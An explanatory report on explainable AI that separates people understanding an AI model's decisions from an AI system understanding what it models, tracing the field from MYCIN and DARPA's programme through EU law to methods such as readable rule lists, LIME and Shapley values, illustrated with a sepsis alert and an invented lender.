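# Explainable AI and the Evaluation of Understanding: People Understanding AI Decisions, AI Systems Understanding Phenomena

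## Who is trying to understand what?

Explainable AI, or XAI, is research on how to make the decisions and workings of artificial intelligence systems understandable to people. It matters most where those decisions affect lives, as in medicine, law and defence. Other researchers study whether an AI system itself understands what it deals with, such as a disease, an electronic circuit or a board game, and how anyone could tell. The two subjects are easy to confuse because in both a person examines an AI system and uses the word "understand".

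A hypothetical example from *Stop comparing spells* (Mangalam and Kiyono, 2026) illustrates the difference. A neural network reads electronic health records and predicts sepsis, a dangerous condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It alerts a hospital ward that the patient in Bed 4 has a 73% probability of sepsis in the next six hours, but the patient looks stable, with normal vital signs and no obvious infection.

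The doctor on duty wants to know why the model gave this patient this number. If the reason is a slow drift in the vital signs that a busy ward could miss, she should probably act. If the reason is that the patient's medication list happens to resemble those of earlier sepsis patients, she may do better to wait. An evaluator hired to decide whether the model is fit for use wants to know whether it has learned anything about sepsis as a process in the body, or only regularities in how hospitals keep records. He doesn't need to focus on the patient in Bed 4.

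Hospital staff already face the doctor's problem. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026), a review of sepsis research, describes a study in which 180 nurses and 107 providers judged 362 alerts from a sepsis early-warning system. Only 30% of the nurses and 9% of the providers said an alert had prompted a change in a patient's care. The lack of reasons for the alerts is only part of the problem, since staff also ignore accurate alerts that come repeatedly, at bad times, or without a clear action to take.

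### The distinction of 2017

Jordi Bieger and Kristinn Thórisson, in *Evaluating Understanding* (2017), distinguished the two cases by who is trying to understand and what they are trying to understand. In the doctor's case, people are trying to understand the AI system's decisions. The evaluator wants to know whether the AI system itself understands some phenomenon, meaning a part of the world that it deals with. Bieger and Thórisson focused mainly on the evaluator's question and proposed four tests (prediction, achieving goals, explanation and re-creation) to check whether general-purpose systems understand their tasks and surroundings. They mentioned the doctor's question largely to distinguish it from their own.

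Bieger and Thórisson also saw a similarity between explaining an AI system's decisions and evaluating its understanding of phenomena. In both cases, people are trying to learn something about the system's internal processes so that they can trust it more. Bieger and Thórisson linked the growing interest in XAI to this need for trust, as AI systems came to affect high-impact and safety-critical work.

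The similarity is looser than it sounds. A doctor might be content to know how the score behaves without knowing how the model produces it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) defines "understandability" in just that way, as a person's grasp of how a model works without any account of its internal structure. An evaluator might likewise hold that a system's understanding consists in what it can do, whatever goes on inside it. Learning about a model's internal processes can also be a reason to trust it less, as when a doctor discovers that the 73% came from a medication list.

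Mangalam and Kiyono give an example, much simpler than a neural network, in which the doctor's question and the evaluator's question get opposite answers. The QT interval on an electrocardiogram, roughly the time the heart's main chambers take to discharge and recover, shortens as the heart speeds up, so doctors correct it for heart rate. Bazett's formula divides the interval by the square root of the time between beats. Any medical student can follow that in minutes, but the formula overcorrects at high heart rates and undercorrects at low ones. The likely cause is the square root itself, which may not match how the heart behaves. A formula can't understand anything, but this one shows that people can completely understand a tool that fits its subject badly. Conversely, a simulation built on sound physiology can be right about the body but too complicated for anyone to follow.

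### Does S understand T?

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), an interdisciplinary review, expresses both questions in one form: "Does S understand T?" S is the understander and T is the target. Most of the review covers cases where S is a machine, but it also considers cases where S is a human being and T is an AI system. Several versions of the question arise in the hospital.

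| Question | S, the understander | T, the target |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the patient in Bed 4 get 73%? | The doctor | One output of the model |
| How does the model score patients in general? | The doctor, or a developer | The model as a whole |
| Does the model grasp anything about sepsis? | The model | Sepsis |
| Do the doctor and the model, working as a unit, grasp what is wrong with this patient? | The doctor and the model together | The patient's condition |

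Filling in the letters prevents a common confusion between the person who asks and the one who understands. The doctor is both. The evaluator asks, but he is not S, and his own understanding of sepsis is not being evaluated. If he looks inside the model for his answer, however, he has to make some sense of what he finds there, and in doing so he is, like the doctor, trying to understand the model.

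T needs to be specified as carefully as S. "Sepsis" could mean the process in the body or the diagnosis that staff record. A model might predict the diagnosis very well while capturing almost nothing about the process. For people trying to understand AI, *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2019) separates understanding why a model made a particular decision from understanding the model itself. Páez argues that these are different levels of one kind of understanding, and that people need some workable picture of the whole model before an explanation of a single decision will mean much to them.

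The hospital's model, S, is a trained model, meaning a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, its parameters, which a training procedure has adjusted on past examples and then left fixed. A finding about one trained model does not necessarily hold for every neural network. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents Delphi-2M, a fairly small research model. The researchers fitted its 2.2 million parameters to the records of 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a British research cohort. Its inputs are a person's past diagnoses, sex, body mass, smoking and drinking, and its outputs are expected rates for more than 1,000 diseases.

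Anyone with a copy of such a model can read every parameter and repeat every step of the arithmetic, but this does not explain in medical terms why one person's score is high. People call the model a black box in this sense. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) adds that opacity depends on who is looking. Developers may be unable to follow the computation, a medical specialist may not know what scientific idea, if any, underlies it, and an ordinary user may lack even a common-sense picture of it.

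### Explanation, and what it is supposed to produce

An explanation is an account of why something happened, given to someone who may or may not understand it afterwards. A doctor, for example, can repeat an explanation word for word to a patient's family without knowing what it implies for another patient.

Páez thinks that XAI took these in the wrong order. The purpose of explaining a model is to make it understandable to the people it concerns, so researchers who cannot say what it is for a person to understand a model have no clear goal for their explanations. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for firmer foundations in the field, finds no consensus among researchers on what an explanation is either. The 34 responses to its survey of researchers covered 40 distinct methods in six classes.

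Explanation also plays a role in both inquiries, and this causes much of the confusion between them. An explanation of the score helps the doctor understand it. Bieger and Thórisson treat an AI system's ability to explain a phenomenon as evidence that the system understands that phenomenon. A system's explanation of why an infection makes blood pressure fall would help show whether it understands sepsis, whereas an explanation of which readings raised the score for Bed 4 is about the system itself. Bieger and Thórisson do not always separate these two kinds of explanation. When they discuss explanation as a test of understanding, they mention the XAI programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, even though that programme aimed to let people understand the decisions of AI systems.

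Philosophers have no agreed theory of understanding, but many start from the idea that understanding something means seeing how its parts fit together. Grimm (2005), in *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*, complained that his colleagues talked of "seeing" and "grasping" without explaining what these involve. He proposed that a person who understands why things turned out one way and not another grasps what the difference depends on. The philosopher James Woodward, whose view Chen and colleagues summarise, connects the metaphor to an ability that can be tested, which is answering the question "What if things had been different?" As a working idea, then, to understand a thing is to see how its elements depend on one another well enough to say what would follow if one of them changed.

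The doctor and the evaluator can both ask what would happen if a measurement were different, so their inquiries are closely related. For example, hospitals measure lactate, a substance in the blood, in patients with suspected sepsis. Suppose the lactate of the patient in Bed 4 had been lower. The doctor wants to know whether the model's score would have been lower too. That is a fact about the model, and she could find it out by changing the number in a copy of the record and running the model again. The evaluator wants to know whether the model is right about what happens to patients whose lactate actually falls. He can't find that out by changing the record, because that doesn't change the lactate in any patient's blood.

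Delphi-2M provides real examples of both sides. For one participant, the researchers used SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to an output, and found that a series of digestive diagnoses had raised the predicted risk of pancreatic cancer 19-fold. This is the kind of answer the doctor wanted. But the model also predicts septicaemia, or blood poisoning, at eight times the rate in people who have any other hospital data on file. Hospitals make 93% of septicaemia diagnoses, and UK Biobank does not have hospital records for every participant and period, so part of what Delphi-2M has learned is whose hospital records the database contains. Some of the link may reflect real patterns of illness and care, but Shmatko and colleagues conclude that some associations of this type are artefacts of the data, and they warn against treating the associations the model has learned as causes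 that a doctor could act on.

Other researchers do claim to answer "what if" questions about the body. *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (2026) describes HealthFormer, a model trained on data from more than 15,000 people and then used to simulate treatments. In a nutrition trial kept out of the training data, the correlation between individuals' predicted and actual changes in diastolic blood pressure (the lower of the two usual readings) over six months was 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is closer to what the evaluator wants than an ordinary forecast, but it is not conclusive. People who start with unusually high readings tend to drift back towards the average on any diet, so part of that correlation could come from the starting values alone.

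### Convincing is not the same as correct

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on systems that process language, show how easily an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Developers can give a model a second component that writes out reasons, and train that component on reasons written by people. Its output will sound like a person's reasons, but nothing in the training makes it match what the model did. On the ward, such a component might write that a rising pulse and falling blood pressure suggest infection, when the score really came from the medication list. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. A doctor could mistake it for the model's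 actual reasoning, whereas with no explanation she would know that she had none.

Faithfulness is harder to check than to define. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and compare the explanation with it, so researchers use indirect measures, each with its own assumptions. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the conclusions vary across tasks and models, and it describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

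Not everyone accepts that an explanation must be strictly true to be useful. Páez points out that scientists learn a great deal from idealised models that are literally false, and he thinks a simplified stand-in for a black box can help people in the same way. This seems right but incomplete. A frictionless plane leaves out something known and usually small, and a physicist can say when the omission starts to matter. The doctor can rely on a simplified account of the sepsis model only if somebody can tell her when its omissions start to matter.

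### "Interpretability" and "explainability"

Researchers use the terms interpretability and explainability inconsistently. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues criticise the "interchangeable misuse" of the two. They describe interpretability as passive, the degree to which a model makes sense to a human observer, and explainability as active, covering whatever a model does to clarify its workings. Yet their glossary defines interpretability as the ability to explain something, or give its meaning, in terms a human can understand, which sounds much like the active notion. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) interviewed 15 people from industry and universities; seven treated the words as interchangeable, and ten tied interpretability to the model's inner workings. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still finds the terminology inconsistent. This often does no harm, but it starts to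 matter, as *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) observes, when someone has to document evidence, compare methods across studies, or tell a regulator what a claim about a model means.

From here on, "explainable AI" and "XAI" refer to all research on methods that make an AI system's decisions or workings understandable to people, including research described as "interpretability". This report uses "interpretability" only in established names and where an author's argument depends on the word. An "observer" is any person or institution outside the AI system that tries to understand it or to judge what it understands, such as the doctor or the evaluator.

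## Why did explainable AI become a research movement?

About forty years before "explainable AI" became a common name for such work, researchers were writing programs that could explain their conclusions. People had written the reasoning in those programs by hand, an advantage that most modern programs lack.

### Programs that replayed their rules

In the early 1970s, researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN, an expert system that diagnosed blood infections. Expert systems store specialists' knowledge as "if–then" rules and chain them together to reach a conclusion. When MYCIN prompted a doctor for a fact about the patient, the doctor could type "WHY" to see the rule it was trying to apply. The doctor could also type "HOW" to see the rules behind a conclusion. These explanations were almost guaranteed to be faithful to the program's reasoning, because they displayed the rules it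 used.

William Clancey, who built a teaching program called GUIDON on top of MYCIN, found that repeating MYCIN's rules to students was a poor way to teach. One rule stopped MYCIN from recommending the antibiotic tetracycline for young children because the drug discolours developing teeth, but the rule did not include that reason. A student could learn the rule without knowing when a doctor might be right to break it. So MYCIN could explain exactly how it reached a decision without containing the medical knowledge that justified it. GUIDON needed extra rules before it could explain the strategy behind a diagnosis.

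SOPHIE, a tutoring program for electronics, had a different limitation. It ultimately relied on a numerical simulation of the circuit, but it explained faults in the qualitative terms a good teacher would use. Students got a helpful account of the circuit, but not of the program's calculations.

David Gunning and David Aha conclude in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) that this early work fell short of what users needed. They argue that a summary of a system's inner workings is not a good explanation, and that the systems were also too brittle for the real world.

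Michael van Lent, William Fisher and Michael Mancuso usually get the credit for the term "explainable artificial intelligence", which they used in a 2004 paper on Full Spectrum Command, a training simulation for US Army officers. After an exercise, in what armies call an after-action review, an officer could select a simulated soldier and ask what it had been doing and why. Programmers had written the soldiers' behaviour, so the program and its records already contained much of the answer.

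### Deep learning and the missing rules

A deep neural network learns its own internal features from examples, so it has no hand-written rules to replay as an explanation. But these networks can be far more accurate than anything programmers produce by hand. In 2012, one won a well-known image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up.

Many researchers came to describe a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Gunning's 2016 briefing for DARPA drew it as a chart, with deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable technique and decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions, at the opposite corner. The chart is labelled "notional", meaning that the positions were not measurements, so much of the movement's early planning rested on a plausible generalisation that nobody had established. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues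 accept that there is a trade-off, but add that people who understand a system better can also correct its faults.

Interest in explainable AI was slow to appear in the research literature. In *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) searched conference papers from 2007 to 2016 for words such as "explain" and "explanation". Use of these words rose slightly in 2016 at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The words were much more common at a cognitive science conference, but that field's purpose is to explain the mind. The search is only a rough measure of interest because it also counted uses that had nothing to do with explaining a model.

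### The DARPA programme

On 11 August 2016, Gunning presented DARPA's plans to researchers who might apply for funding. His slides listed what a user would want to know from an AI system: why it did one thing and not another, when it succeeds or fails, when to trust it, and how to correct its errors. The programme aimed to let people "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The word "appropriately" matters because users don't benefit from trusting a system more when it is wrong.

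DARPA wanted end users, people who depend on a system's decisions while doing other work, to understand those decisions. It chose two settings. In one, software searches large collections of images, video and other data and makes recommendations to an intelligence analyst, who has to decide which to pursue and which are false alarms. In the other, an operator sends an autonomous aircraft on simulated missions, reads its explanation in an after-action review, and decides which tasks to give it next.

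Gunning divided the work into explainable models, interfaces that present explanations, and the psychology of explanation. He expected 8 to 12 teams to build systems, each with specialists in machine learning and human–computer interaction and roughly $800,000 to $2 million in funding per year. DARPA funded 11 such teams, and the four-year programme began in May 2017.

For the models, DARPA had three strategies in mind:

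- **Deep explanation** meant changing neural networks so that they learned features people could recognise, or adding a component that generates explanations.
- **Interpretable models** meant using techniques that learn a more structured or causal model from the start.
- **Model induction** meant treating any model as a black box and inferring a simpler, approximate model from its behaviour.

The teams' projects varied considerably. According to Gunning and Aha, a team at Charles River Analytics looked inside a trained model for concepts that people in the field already use, then systematically included or removed those concepts to see how the model's output changed. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed using a model of the user's existing beliefs to choose explanations.

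A separate team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. It reviewed philosophical and psychological research on explanation and collected real cases of people explaining complex systems to each other. DARPA also wanted the team to build a computational model that could predict which explanations would work, then check its predictions against the results of the programme's experiments.

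The evaluation plan was unusually demanding for its time. Gunning and Aha write that an automatic measure of explainability would be convenient, but that an explanation is only effective if it helps somebody, so the evaluators had to run experiments with people. They planned to measure:

- users' satisfaction, from their ratings of how clear and useful an explanation was;
- users' mental models, meaning their internal pictures of how the system worked, for example by asking them to predict what it would do;
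- performance on the task;
- whether users trusted the system when they should;
- whether users could find and correct its errors, which DARPA treated as "extra credit".

Participants would work with a system that gave full explanations, partial explanations or none, or with a standard system that had not been built to give explanations. Comparing the same system with and without explanations shows what the explanations contribute. Comparing it with the standard system shows whether making a system explainable has reduced its accuracy.

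In the question "Does S understand T?", S was always the user and T was always the AI system. The evaluators also scored how well each system had learned its task, but a system could have scored high by learning a quirk of the data. It could also have done well on every measure of explanation by helping analysts understand accurately how it exploited that quirk.

### What DARPA reported

Matt Turek, who later led the programme, reported in a July 2021 briefing, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, that about 12,700 people had taken part in its user studies. About 10,800 of them worked through the experiments unsupervised, for example on an online crowdwork platform, and researchers guided the other 1,900.

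Users preferred systems that explained their decisions over systems that only gave decisions. Explanations improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough for help to matter. They were most useful in unusual cases and when the AI system was wrong, but the mental effort of interpreting them could make people perform worse. In work on self-driving cars, letting users give the system advice raised their trust well beyond what explanations alone achieved.

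The briefing lists these findings as takeaways but doesn't give effect sizes. The findings on preference and trust are the least informative about understanding, because people can prefer and trust a false explanation. The findings on performance are more useful, and more qualified than the programme's original pitch that explanations were essential.

One study shows the difference between understanding an algorithm and understanding a disease. Researchers at Rutgers University and GE Healthcare worked on an algorithm that looks for pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung. They explained its decisions by showing radiologists selected examples of what it had learned. The radiologists then predicted the algorithm's answers better than they predicted the condition. This is good evidence that they had formed a working picture of the algorithm. It doesn't show that the algorithm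 was right about the patients, because people can learn to predict a system's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

Despite the supposed trade-off between explainability and accuracy, work on explanation can sometimes make a system more accurate. The Berkeley team used a technique developed for explanation to check whether an image classifier was relying on the same kind of evidence as it had in training. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on pictures of aircraft, though these are small gains on narrow tasks.

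### The argument from trust

The main argument for all this work was about trust. People have to act on a system's output and often can't check it directly. Proponents argued that people who can see the reasons for an output can tell when to accept it. Doran and colleagues asked whether anyone who would be held accountable for a machine's decision would trust it blindly. They suspected that many analysts already did, by choice or because they had no alternative.

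In medicine, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues argue that specialists need far more than a yes or no from a model to support their diagnosis. In defence, DARPA's analyst needs to know whether a recommendation supports or contradicts her hypothesis. A November 2017 DARPA update applied the same reasoning to transport, security, finance and law.

But the argument changes in credit and criminal justice, because the person with the most at stake usually isn't the user. A loan applicant doesn't operate the scoring system, but she wants reasons so she can challenge the decision or improve her chances next time. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered the case of Eric Loomis, whose sentencing judge had seen a risk score from a commercial program, COMPAS. Loomis objected that he couldn't check the score because the company kept its method secret. The court allowed judges to use such scores,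 with warnings about their limits.

COMPAS was opaque to Loomis because its makers wouldn't disclose how it worked. Doran and colleagues count both undisclosed systems and deep networks as opaque. Disclosure would have helped Loomis's lawyers, but they would have learned little from a deep network's parameters.

The argument also assumes that people need to understand a system before they can safely rely on it, which critics dispute. Even so, it attracted a great many researchers. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of research publications, in December 2019. They found that papers on interpretable models had appeared for years, but interest in techniques for explaining AI models spread through the research community only from 2017. Their survey covered about 400 contributions.

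That timing fits the DARPA programme, but it doesn't prove that DARPA caused the growth. Deep learning was spreading into new industries at the same time, and the European Union had just adopted a data-protection law.

Studies with users did not keep pace. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* cites a review of work from 2019 to 2021 that started with 165 articles and found only 34 systems that met its criteria, including that the system actually generate explanations. Most of the 34 did little to help users understand the AI system. Ashley Suh, a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, has since voiced concern that developers call systems explainable without testing them on the people who are supposed to understand them, a test DARPA had planned for in 2016.

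### What the law asks for

Many researchers believed that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, contained a "right to explanation". The regulation is less clear than that, although *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* still presents the right as settled. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where the law permits such decisions, the person affected can usually demand human intervention and contest the result, but the article does not mention explanation. A right to an explanation of the decision appears only in Recital 71, part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but is not legally binding.

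The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, but lawyers have disagreed about what that phrase means. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it promised only a general description of how a system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision.

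The EU Court of Justice settled much of this on 27 February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to get from the personal data to the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed list of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

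The Court suggested that a company might tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. This would answer a "what if" question about the scoring system, like the one the doctor could answer by changing the lactate value in a copy of a patient's record. The understander is the customer, and the target is one decision. The customer could receive everything the Court required without learning whether the score helps predict who pays their phone bill.

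The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers more people. Its main provisions on understanding apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants.

| Provision | Who must be able to understand | What they must be able to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system | The system's output, well enough to interpret it and use it appropriately |
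| Article 14 | The people assigned to oversee the system | Its capacities and limitations, and how to interpret its output |
| Article 86 | A person whom a decision seriously and adversely affects | The system's role in the decision, and the main elements of the decision |

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on a system. Article 86 requires an account of the decision and of the system's part in it. An organisation might give this account while saying little about how the model works, even though Article 86 sounds the most generous of the three provisions. It also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

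The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had postponed these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate. Article 86 is in a different chapter from Articles 13 and 14, but it covers only high-risk systems, so its practical force also depends on when that classification takes effect.

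Aviation and medical regulators have issued more specific guidance. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency distinguished between what engineers, certifying authorities and accident investigators need to understand and what pilots and air traffic controllers need during operations. An investigator can spend months on a system's records, but a pilot needs a small amount of relevant information at the right moment.

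In 2024, regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published joint principles on transparency for medical devices. They want developers to give health professionals, patients and others appropriate information about a device, including its logic "when available", a qualifier that allows for devices whose logic nobody can state.

None of these texts addresses whether an AI system itself understands credit, flight or disease. Regulators come closest when they ask for evidence of performance. For example, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust.

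### The dispute within the movement

Some researchers now want to abandon much of the project. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a February 2026 position paper with contributors from many universities and several large technology companies, argues that reform would only deepen the field's confusion.

Part of its complaint is that researchers use unclear terms and pursue incompatible goals under one name. Some want to earn end users' trust, some want to help developers find bugs, and others want to satisfy regulators. The complaint about terms is fair, since researchers use "interpretability" and "explainability" inconsistently, but Doran and colleagues had already made it in 2017.

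The charge about goals is weaker, because different goals can be compatible. Doran and colleagues compare an AI system to a doctor, who explains a diagnosis to a patient through a few important signs and to a colleague through the technical reasoning. Turek likewise distinguished developers, end users and policymakers, who want explanations for different reasons. The goals do conflict when people claim success at one as success at another. For example, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* reports that explanation methods have mostly helped developers with debugging, although DARPA intended them for end users.

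The paper also argues, more fundamentally, that explaining a black-box model, M₁, with a second, simpler model, M₂, is either unnecessary or never finished. If M₂ describes M₁ completely and faithfully, then people can understand M₁ after all, and it never needed a separate explanation. If M₂ is incomplete or unfaithful, the relationship between the two models is itself opaque, so explaining it takes a third model, M₃, which raises the same problem, and so on.

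This does not follow. A simplified model, like the frictionless plane, can be useful if people know where it goes wrong, and they can find that out without M₃ by testing the simplified model and the original on new cases. The first half of the argument also has a problem, since an explanation that reveals how a model works has succeeded, even if nobody needs it afterwards.

The paper's argument also depends heavily on how it defines XAI. It says it adopts DARPA's framework, but it criticizes only explanations produced after the fact for opaque models. DARPA's plan also included building models that people could understand from the start. The paper supports such models, so its criticism doesn't apply to everything DARPA called explainable AI.

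Its warning about what explanations describe is harder to dismiss. As the lactate example showed, a fact about a model's score may not be true of sepsis, but a doctor reading an explanation of the score may assume it is. The risk grows when developers promote explanations to doctors as a reason to trust a model's medical advice.

The paper proposes replacing explanations for end users with review by qualified experts, who would test a system's outputs and certify those that prove reliable. It compares this to the use of acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have used safely for decades although scientists don't fully understand how it works. Developers could keep studying the insides of their models, provided they didn't present the results as explanations of the world.

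Some researchers who want to reform XAI would keep explanations but have experts check them. The movement for human-centred explainable AI, associated with Upol Ehsan, focuses more on the people and organisations around a system. In one of its case studies, a system called Kuro was 90% accurate, but only 10% of its intended users engaged with it, a problem that better algorithms alone would not have solved.

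*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* argues that an expert who approves an unfaithful explanation only makes misinformation seem more credible. This is a strong argument against asking a doctor whether an explanation sounds right, but a much weaker one against testing an explanation by changing a model's inputs and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

Certification also does not meet the needs of the customer in the Dun & Bradstreet case. A certificate showing that a credit-scoring system is reliable across thousands of applicants could help a phone company decide whether to use it. But an applicant could not learn from the certificate which of her data led to the refusal, or whether those data were wrong.

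## How do explanation methods describe an AI system's decisions?

A lender can explain a refusal to an applicant in two ways. It can use a model simple enough for her to read, or it can use a model that nobody can read and explain the refusal afterwards with a separate method. Researchers call the second kind of explanation post hoc, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues organise their survey around the division between readable models and post hoc explanations. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) also distinguishes global explanations, which cover a model's logic as a whole, from local ones, which cover a single decision.

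The example of an invented lender makes the methods easier to compare. Its model gives an applicant one point for every £1,000 of yearly income and subtracts one for every £1,000 of debt. It subtracts another ten if her debt is more than a third of her income. Anyone with at least 20 points gets a loan.

The applicant earns £30,000 and owes £12,000. Her debt is more than a third of her income, so she scores 30 − 12 − 10 = 8 points, and the lender refuses her. Unlike the applicant, readers can see the whole rule and check any explanation against it.

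### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives two examples of readable models that predict whether someone will be arrested again after release. One is a list of three rules, which an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The model predicts an arrest within two years if the person:

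- is a man aged 18 to 20;
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences; or
- has more than three earlier offences.

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. According to Rudin, this list has about the same error rates in that county as COMPAS, the program in the Loomis case, which uses more than 130 factors.

The other example is a points table for the risk of arrest within three years. A person gets one point for having at least two earlier arrests and one for being 18 to 24 at release, and loses a point for being 40 or older. Two further items concern the person's arrest record. A total of −1 means a risk of 11.9%, and a total of 4 means 95.3%. A 22-year-old with two earlier arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, has two points and a risk of 73.1%.

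Doctors and criminologists have written tables like this by hand for decades. The algorithms produce them by balancing accuracy against length. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of a rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to earn its place.

An additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, is also readable if it is small enough. The invented lender's model would be additive without its ten-point penalty, which depends on income and debt together.

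The explanation of a readable model is the model itself, so it can't be unfaithful. But it doesn't explain why the patterns the model uses exist. Rudin says that a feature's importance in a purely predictive model doesn't reflect a causal relationship. Many different models may also fit the same records about equally well, so two lenders could honestly publish different rules learned from the same customers. Models also become harder to read as they grow, and Páez quotes the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's warning that an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

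Decisions about images are harder to explain because a single pixel means nothing to a person. Rudin describes a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs, such as the typical head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the similarities. The network uses these comparisons to compute its decision. However, it learns its own measure of similarity, so a person can see which throat it matched but not what made the two throats similar.

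### LIME: a simple model of nearby cases

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, works with any model because it only needs the model's inputs and outputs. It explains one decision at a time:

1. It describes the case in parts that people recognise, such as words in a text, patches of a picture, or the figures on a loan application.
2. It makes many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting words or greying out patches.
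3. It runs the black box on each copy and records the output.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. It fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few features.

In the last step, LIME looks for the simple model that minimises the total, over all copies, of

weight × (black box's output − simple model's output)²

while using no more than a set number of features. The user sees those features and how strongly each one pushed the output up or down.

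An explanation can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It was 94% accurate on messages kept out of its training, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

If every altered copy of the loan applicant stays within £1,000 of her real income and debt, the ten-point penalty applies to all of them. LIME's simple model therefore adds one point for each £1,000 of income and subtracts one for each £1,000 of debt. It fits every copy perfectly but omits the one-third rule.

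Now suppose LIME uses nine copies that are more spread out, combining incomes of £24,000, £30,000 and £36,000 with debts of £8,000, £12,000 and £16,000. The penalty doesn't apply to four of them. To keep the arithmetic simple, we give all nine equal weight. The best fit is then about 1.3 points per £1,000 of income and −2.25 points per £1,000 of debt. The lender's model hasn't changed, but debt now looks much more important.

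LIME also can't describe anything that can't be expressed in terms of its chosen parts. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", which no list of patches could explain. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the copies and showing the user the result. This is sensible, but the first explanation of the loan would have scored perfectly on that measure.

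### Shapley values: dividing up a score

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to AI models in SHAP, the method that the Delphi-2M researchers used to explain a prediction of pancreatic cancer. The players are the features, and the payout is the gap between the model's output for this case and its typical output. The share of feature i is

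φᵢ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum covers every group S of features that leaves out i, including the empty group. S contains s features, and v(S) is the model's output when those features have the applicant's values and the others have typical values. The formula amounts to switching features one at a time from their typical values to the applicant's, measuring how much the output changes when i switches, and averaging that change over every possible order.

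SHAP normally averages over many people to get its typical values, but one reference customer will do here. She earns £45,000 and owes £6,000.

| Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| £45,000 (reference) | £6,000 (reference) | 39 |
| £30,000 (applicant) | £6,000 (reference) | 24 |
| £45,000 (reference) | £12,000 (applicant) | 33 |
| £30,000 (applicant) | £12,000 (applicant) | 8 |

If income switches first, it lowers the score by 15 points, from 39 to 24, and debt then lowers it by 16. If debt switches first, it lowers the score by 6 points, and income then lowers it by 25. The average for income is (15 + 25) / 2 = 20 points, and for debt it is (16 + 6) / 2 = 11 points. Together they account for the whole gap of 31 points.

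Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that give each feature an amount and add the amounts up, only this one has three properties they consider desirable:

- The amounts add up to the model's actual output.
- A feature that is missing from the case gets nothing.
- If the model changes so that a feature contributes more, or the same, whatever the other features are, then its share doesn't fall.

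They also showed that LIME's usual settings don't produce Shapley values.

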